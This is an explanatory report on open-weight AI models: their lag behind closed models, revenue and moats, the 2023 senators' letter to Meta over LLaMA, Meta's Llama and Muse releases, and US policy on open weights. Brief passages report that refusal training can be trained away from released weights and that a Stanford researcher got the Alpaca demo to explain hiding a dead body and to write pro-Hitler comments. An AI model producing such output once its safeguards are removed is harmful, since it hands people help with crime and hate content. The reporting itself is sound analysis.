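Chinese companies now make the strongest open models. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose for recent models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model at cybersecurity tasks in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

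American companies release open models too, but these have trailed the Chinese ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scores 140.8 on Epoch's index, while a Qwen model that Alibaba released eleven days earlier scores 145.8.

This supply depends on companies whose policies on releasing weights can change. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has recently leaned towards keeping models closed.

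### How far open models are behind

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model's score had to be strictly higher. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate of the lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. On this measure, open models have kept pace with closed ones since 2023 but have not gained on them.

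Other measurements give similar results:

- On an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, according to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. It scored 51, and Claude Fable 5 scored 60.
- In cybersecurity, Epoch AI puts the lag at six to seven months. The British government's AI institute found four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).
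- On a test about assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months.

The real lag is probably somewhat longer than the general indexes suggest. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. Companies that keep their weights closed also don't always release their best models, so outsiders can't include those models in the comparison.

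Cloutier and colleagues are more favourable to Sernau. They timed how long open models took to match the first closed model of each new kind. An open model passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, after about 17 months. Matching o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, took 8.5 months, and matching Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of reliable AI agents, took 4.8 months. They conclude that the time halves with each generation, but this trend is based on only three points, and the last depends on which closed model is chosen as the starting point. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass it.

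Sernau wrote that open models would "eventually eclipse" OpenAI's, and Kimi K3's win over Fable 5 is the closest they have come to doing so. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their daily work. They say this is because Anthropic has built better products around its model and because developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble public benchmarks.

### Whether small models overtook large ones

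Small models have improved greatly. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI also found that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

But these small models caught up with older large ones, while the companies with the most computing power moved on to newer ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the open model that finally passed GPT-3.5 Turbo, has 31 times as many parameters as Vicuna-13B. There are also limits to how far a developer can shrink a model. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%.

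The progress did not come from stacking $100 add-ons either. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, about seven times as many as Meta used for Llama 2-70B. Small models got better largely because companies spent more on training them, with large data sets rather than the small ones Sernau recommended. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens, or 250 per parameter, extending LLaMA's approach of training longer. The model came close to OpenAI's GPT-4o at about a sixth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

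### Whether customers stopped paying

Sernau's clearest mistake was about revenue. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and more than 1,900 customers had each spent at least $1 million over the previous twelve months. OpenAI's revenue for the quarter was $10 billion, almost three times what it was a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Together, the two companies sold about $27 billion of access to closed models in three months, while anyone could download models that were a few months behind.

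Part of the explanation is that running a model costs money even when its weights are free. A large model needs expensive hardware, so most businesses that choose an open one pay another company to run it. The savings over a closed model have to be big enough to justify switching.

Low prices did attract users. By August 2026, Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice as many as OpenAI's developer API had handled at the end of March. Chinese models are among the most popular on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models, though Epoch AI points out that most Claude users don't go through it. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant describes a client who accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of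 businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential".

So far the market has grown fast enough for both kinds of model. In July figures from Vercel, which gives developers access to AI models, the average price per token fell by 13.6%. But customers used 59% more tokens and spent 37% more overall, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*.

Anthropic told investors that it was profitable in the third quarter on an adjusted basis (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). OpenAI's adjusted losses widened, and it is still far from profitable (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Its annualised revenue then stayed at about $50 billion for the two months to the end of November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue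 Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*).

### What the moat turned out to be

Computing power is the most obvious candidate. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In 2025 it spent more than ten times the combined total of MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), two of the leading Chinese developers of open models. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considers three ways for poorer companies to make up for having less computing power: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the output of the leaders' models. The first two help rich companies about as much as poor ones. The third, often called distillation, might cut the computing power needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling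 Claude. If some of their progress comes from distillation, open models are close behind partly because their developers can train on the output of closed ones.

Customers' habits are another advantage. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, while the difficulty of switching lasts. Its example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which businesses have built into the systems they use to test and release software. Replacing the model there is much harder than downloading a new one. In the memo, Sernau treated the quality of the model as the whole product and wrote little about this kind of advantage.

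There is still a good case for the memo. Google took much of Sernau's advice and now publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models. OpenAI followed with gpt-oss. He was also right that secrets don't last, since several companies had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. The moat is also a burden, since it costs $10 billion a quarter to maintain. Anthropic has committed itself to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and OpenAI won back customers partly by cutting its prices aggressively. Shayne Longpre, who researches AI policy at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that he thinks the moat is shrinking. A defender of Sernau could say that he was early, and that the test will come if closed models stop improving quickly and customers no longer gain much by paying for the newest one.

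That defence doesn't work for his claim about Meta. Developers moved to Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi when these suited them better, and Meta lost their free labour. In April 2026 Meta released its Muse Spark model without publishing the weights.

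## What did the senators ask Meta, and what did Meta and Washington do next?

On 6 June 2023, three months after the leak, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risks of releasing LLaMA. Neither Meta nor the senators seem to have published a reply, and six weeks later Meta released Llama 2 on much looser terms. Meta kept its new Muse Spark model closed in April 2026, but has since published the weights of two Muse models. The two senators proposed a licensing system for advanced models, but the federal government later chose to encourage open weights. The review system it set up in 2026 covers only closed models.

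### The letter

Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. In May they had held a hearing with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus of New York University, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023).

In their letter (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, 2023), the senators conceded that open access lets more people find and fix weaknesses, and allows research that is harder to do on a closed system like GPT-4. They also worried that a few large companies could dominate AI, and thought open models could help prevent it.

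Their complaint was that Meta had been careless. It should have known that LLaMA would spread, they wrote, and it "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment". They argued that a company can update a closed model when people abuse it, whereas a model released to the public stays available to criminals for good. Meta had until 15 June to answer nine groups of questions:

1. How had it assessed the risk of LLaMA reaching unauthorised people, whom had it consulted, and how many researchers had it approved?
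2. What had it done since the leak to limit the damage and track misuse, including any takedown notices?
3. What had it done during and after training to prevent abuse?
4. Had it changed its policies on sharing models?
5. Had it considered safer kinds of access, such as an online interface?
6. Did it have guidelines for when a model should not be public?
7. How did it evaluate risks before a release, and could it publish the results, as OpenAI had for GPT-4?
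8. Had it trained LLaMA on data from Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp users?
9. When did it use people's personal data for AI research?

On the eighth question, the LLaMA paper lists only public sources of training data. But Goldman reported in 2024 that Meta was by then training its AI models on public Facebook and Instagram posts.

### How well the senators' claims hold up

The senators illustrated LLaMA's lack of safeguards with a request for a note "pretending to be someone's son asking for money", which ChatGPT had refused to write and LLaMA would write. But OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests, while LLaMA was a base model without such training. Comparing LLaMA with an early version of GPT-3 would have been fairer.

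The example does show what Meta had distributed. Training LLaMA to refuse harmful requests would have helped only a little, because anyone with the weights could have trained it to stop refusing. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that they expected people to get round Alpaca's safeguards once its weights were available.

The senators also found it stunning that Meta appeared "not to have even considered the ethical implication" of releasing LLaMA publicly. This was an overstatement, since the LLaMA paper has a section on bias, toxicity and misinformation, and the model card, a short document that came with the model, has a section headed "Ethical considerations". The card warns that LLaMA can produce harmful, offensive or false text and that nobody should build products on it without first looking into the risks. But neither document discusses what would happen if the weights spread beyond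 approved researchers, which was the senators' main concern. Meta's lawyers and policy staff had warned about misuse before the release, although the senators could not have known this in June 2023.

The senators were right that OpenAI had published much more about safety testing for GPT-4 than Meta had for LLaMA. But Meta had disclosed LLaMA's size, design and training data, all of which OpenAI had kept secret for GPT-4.

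The senators also claimed that LLaMA differed from earlier public models in its "size and sophistication". LLaMA was better than those models, but not unusually large. Its largest version has 65 billion parameters, while BLOOM, which anyone could download from the summer of 2022, has 176 billion.

### Why Stanford closed the Alpaca demo

The senators wrote that Stanford had taken Alpaca down "over providing incorrect information and troubling responses". Taori and colleagues gave different reasons in a notice they added to their announcement. They said that they had mostly achieved their goal of making the research accessible, that hosting was expensive, and that their content filters were inadequate.

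Tatsunori Hashimoto, the professor who led the project, put more weight on safety. In a New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald, he said the group had become "increasingly concerned about misuse potential beyond a research setting". The Times had seen screenshots in which another Stanford researcher, Moussa Doumbouya, got the system to explain how to dispose of a dead body without being caught and to write comments supporting Hitler's views. In a private chat, Doumbouya compared distributing the technology to the public to making a grenade available to everyone in a grocery store.

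The senators were right about the troubling responses but left out the cost. False answers are less likely to have been the reason for closing the demo, since Taori and colleagues had said from the start that Alpaca made things up. The senators also did not mention the demo's safeguards, which filtered text with OpenAI's moderation tool and marked the output so that others could detect it. Closing the website stopped people from using that copy, but Stanford had already published the training data and code.

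### Evidence of misuse

The senators had little evidence that anyone had used LLaMA to cause harm. Their only example of its use outside research was a Vice report about people using it to write Tinder profiles and automate their Tinder conversations. Doumbouya's results showed what Alpaca could produce, but he was a researcher testing it. When LLaMA leaked, Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, had predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attacks". Vipul Ved Prakash, the chief executive of Together, replied that spammers had cheaper ways of writing messages. Together was building an open replacement for LLaMA, so Prakash had a commercial interest in open models, but he had also helped build a widely used anti-spam system.

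The most serious case emerged on 1 November 2024, when Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at army institutes, had adapted an early Llama model for military use. Goldman writes that China's army had built military applications, which overstates the evidence. Reuters relied on academic papers, mainly one from June 2024 about ChatBIT, a chatbot for gathering and processing intelligence. The researchers had fine-tuned it on about 100,000 military dialogues, a small data set, and did not say in the paper whether anyone had put it into service. We can also learn little about the leak from this case, because the base model had 13 billion parameters, a size in which Meta released both LLaMA and Llama 2, and by then anyone could download Llama 2 from Meta.

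It is hard to know how much misuse went unnoticed, because Meta cannot see what people do with LLaMA on their own computers. OpenAI, by contrast, can look through its customers' requests and ban accounts. The senators asked Meta to describe how it tracked the model's "end use", but Meta could hardly do this unless the results appeared on Facebook or its other platforms. LeCun thought social networks were the right place to deal with the problem. He told The New York Times that nobody can prevent people from creating dangerous information, "but you can stop it from being disseminated". That might work for propaganda on Facebook, but it would do nothing about malware or a fraudulent email to someone's parents.

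### Reactions to the letter

Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but told a company meeting that week that Meta remained committed to an "open science-based approach". Any written answer Meta later gave the senators does not appear to be public.

Several people VentureBeat spoke to saw the letter as a threat to open models in general. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, called it a "nasty gram" with an implied "or else". He expected lawmakers to regulate open source without passing a law, by pressuring the companies that host open models. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, said it almost felt as if OpenAI and Congress were working together. Steven Weber, a professor at Berkeley, thought Microsoft, acting through OpenAI, was as afraid of open models as it had been of Linux in the 1990s.

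None of them offered evidence of coordination, and the senators' worry about a few dominant companies counts against it. Altman had told the same subcommittee three weeks earlier that he supported a new agency to regulate AI, which probably made people suspicious.

Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI lab, accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam or disinformation. But he did not consider its release an unacceptable risk, because it was less capable than the largest closed models and not dramatically bigger than earlier open ones. He wanted rules for all AI developers, and thought it was often better to regulate how people use a technology than whether they can get it. Manning and Falcon also pointed out that the United Arab Emirates had just released a better open model, and Falcon asked what the US government could do about that.

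### Why Meta released Llama 2

The letter did not stop Meta from releasing Llama 2 on 18 July 2023. The model was free for research and commercial use, and anyone who accepted the licence could download the weights.

According to Goldman, demand for the leaked model surprised Meta's leaders. Businesses wanted a model they could adapt and control. A law firm could train its own version and own the result, and a healthcare company could monitor how the model handled patients' data. People wrote directly to Zuckerberg, LeCun and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer. LeCun recalled them saying that Meta had to open-source LLaMA because it could "create an entire industry, like a new internet".

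The executives debated the question in weekly calls. LeCun again argued for openness, supported by Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's AI research group. Others asked how Meta could charge for something it had given away, and what its legal position would be if someone used the model "to go on a hacking spree". Zuckerberg listened to all sides and then, as LeCun remembers it, said, "Okay, we're just going to do it." LeCun had wanted an open release from the start, so he may overstate how much the leak changed other people's minds. But the leak did give him proof, which he had lacked in February, that many businesses and developers wanted the model.

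Meta also addressed one of the senators' complaints, whether or not the senators influenced that decision. Alongside the base models, it released chat versions of Llama 2 trained to refuse dangerous requests, and it described its safety testing at length. People who wanted a model without those refusals could still download the base version.

Under Llama 2's licence, companies with more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needed separate permission from Meta, a rule aimed mainly at its large competitors. Licensees also could not use Llama 2's output to improve other language models. These limits kept Llama 2 outside the strict definition of open source. Meta did not disclose the training data either. Clegg compared critics such as the Open Source Initiative to people who insist that vinyl is the only good way to listen to music, and said that only a handful of scientific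 and low-performing models would meet their definition.

The limits made little difference to most developers. By November 2024, people had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times. Zuckerberg had argued in the summer of 2024 that giving Llama away did not undercut Meta's revenue the way it would for a company that sold access to models. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, the way Meta's apps depend on Apple's and Google's phones.

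### Muse Spark, closed and then partly open

Llama 4 was poorly received in April 2025, and critics accused Meta of gaming benchmarks. Zuckerberg rebuilt the company's AI organisation that summer. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, to run a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

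The group's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026 as a closed model. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy. People could use the model in Meta's app and on its website, and selected partners could try a developer interface. Meta did not disclose the model's size, design or training data. According to VentureBeat's launch report, Muse Spark scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index of AI capability, up from 18 for Llama 4 Maverick and within five points of the leaders.

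Wang called the model "step one" and said Meta planned to open-source future versions. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg made a similar promise. Some developers suspected that Meta was closing its models now that it had a competitive one. Meta was also preparing to offer businesses access to Muse through its own interface, so it could now lose customers by giving the weights away.

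Meta has partly kept the promise. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on data from the closed Muse Spark models. Quantisation to 4 bits helped shrink it to under 20 GB, small enough to run on a computer with one consumer graphics card, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). The same day, Zuckerberg published an essay promising more open releases and asking the US government to remove regulatory obstacles to them.

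When Muse Spark 1.3 followed in September, Meta would not say whether it would open the weights, Constantin reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). On 15 October it released Muse Spark Open, the older version 1.2, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). The model has 816 billion parameters, more than 12 times as many as the largest LLaMA, but uses only 42 billion of them at a time. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta recommends running it at home on two Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each. That much memory allows at most about 10 bits per weight, so home users need a quantised copy.

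Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and checked it against an internal risk framework before release. The senators had asked about this kind of assessment in 2023, although Meta set the thresholds itself. The licence has "limited commercial terms", which Meta says let many developers use the model for free. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) treats the release as a change of direction. However, Meta is keeping its more advanced Muse Wonder closed, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

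| Released | Model | Who could get the weights from Meta at release |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Approved researchers |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Anyone except the largest companies |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Most people and companies, under a restricted licence |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Nobody |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Anyone |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Nobody |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Anyone, with limits on commercial use |

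### US policy on open weights

In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley followed their letter with a proposal for a law that would require developers of advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4 to hold a licence from an independent body. To get one, developers would have to manage risks, test models before release and report harmful incidents. The senators did not single out open weights, but a company would have trouble reporting incidents if it released a model's weights and could not see how people used them. Congress did not pass the proposal.

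President Biden ordered a study of open weights that October, and the Commerce Department published its report in July 2024. Officials looked at marginal risk, meaning the harm people could do with open weights beyond what they could already do with closed models or a search engine. They found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. They recommended that the government monitor the most capable open models and be ready to act if the risks grew. The senators had not made this comparison in their letter, and most of their examples of actual abuse involved ChatGPT or an image generator.

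The Trump administration went further in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which made encouraging open models a federal goal. Officials argued that start-ups, researchers and businesses with sensitive data needed open models, and that these models could become global standards, so the leading ones should be American. Developers would still decide whether to release their weights. By then, Chinese companies were publishing some of the strongest open models, and restricting American models would not have stopped them.

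In 2026, concern about more powerful models brought back some oversight. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he still rejected "overly burdensome regulation". In August, officials showed AI companies a voluntary framework under which the government would review new models for 30 days before release.

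According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and its text cannot be read as restricting open models after their release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. The senators took almost the opposite position in 2023, when they thought open models were harder to control. Under the framework as Axios describes it, Muse Spark Open would be exempt, while an equally capable closed model might not be.

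The exemption may not last. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). They were separately negotiating over whether to restrict the use of Chinese models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Later that month, the White House left open-weight AI off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security, according to Stan's *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026), though it still had to produce a separate plan for AI.

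The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and noted that it was still unclear which models it covered.

The government has also tried export controls. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers, according to Khawam (2026) in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Meta could not switch off LLaMA after the leak, and it cannot switch off Muse Spark Open. Khawam argues that export controls can still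 reduce the risks of open models, but only if the government applies them at the right points, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them.
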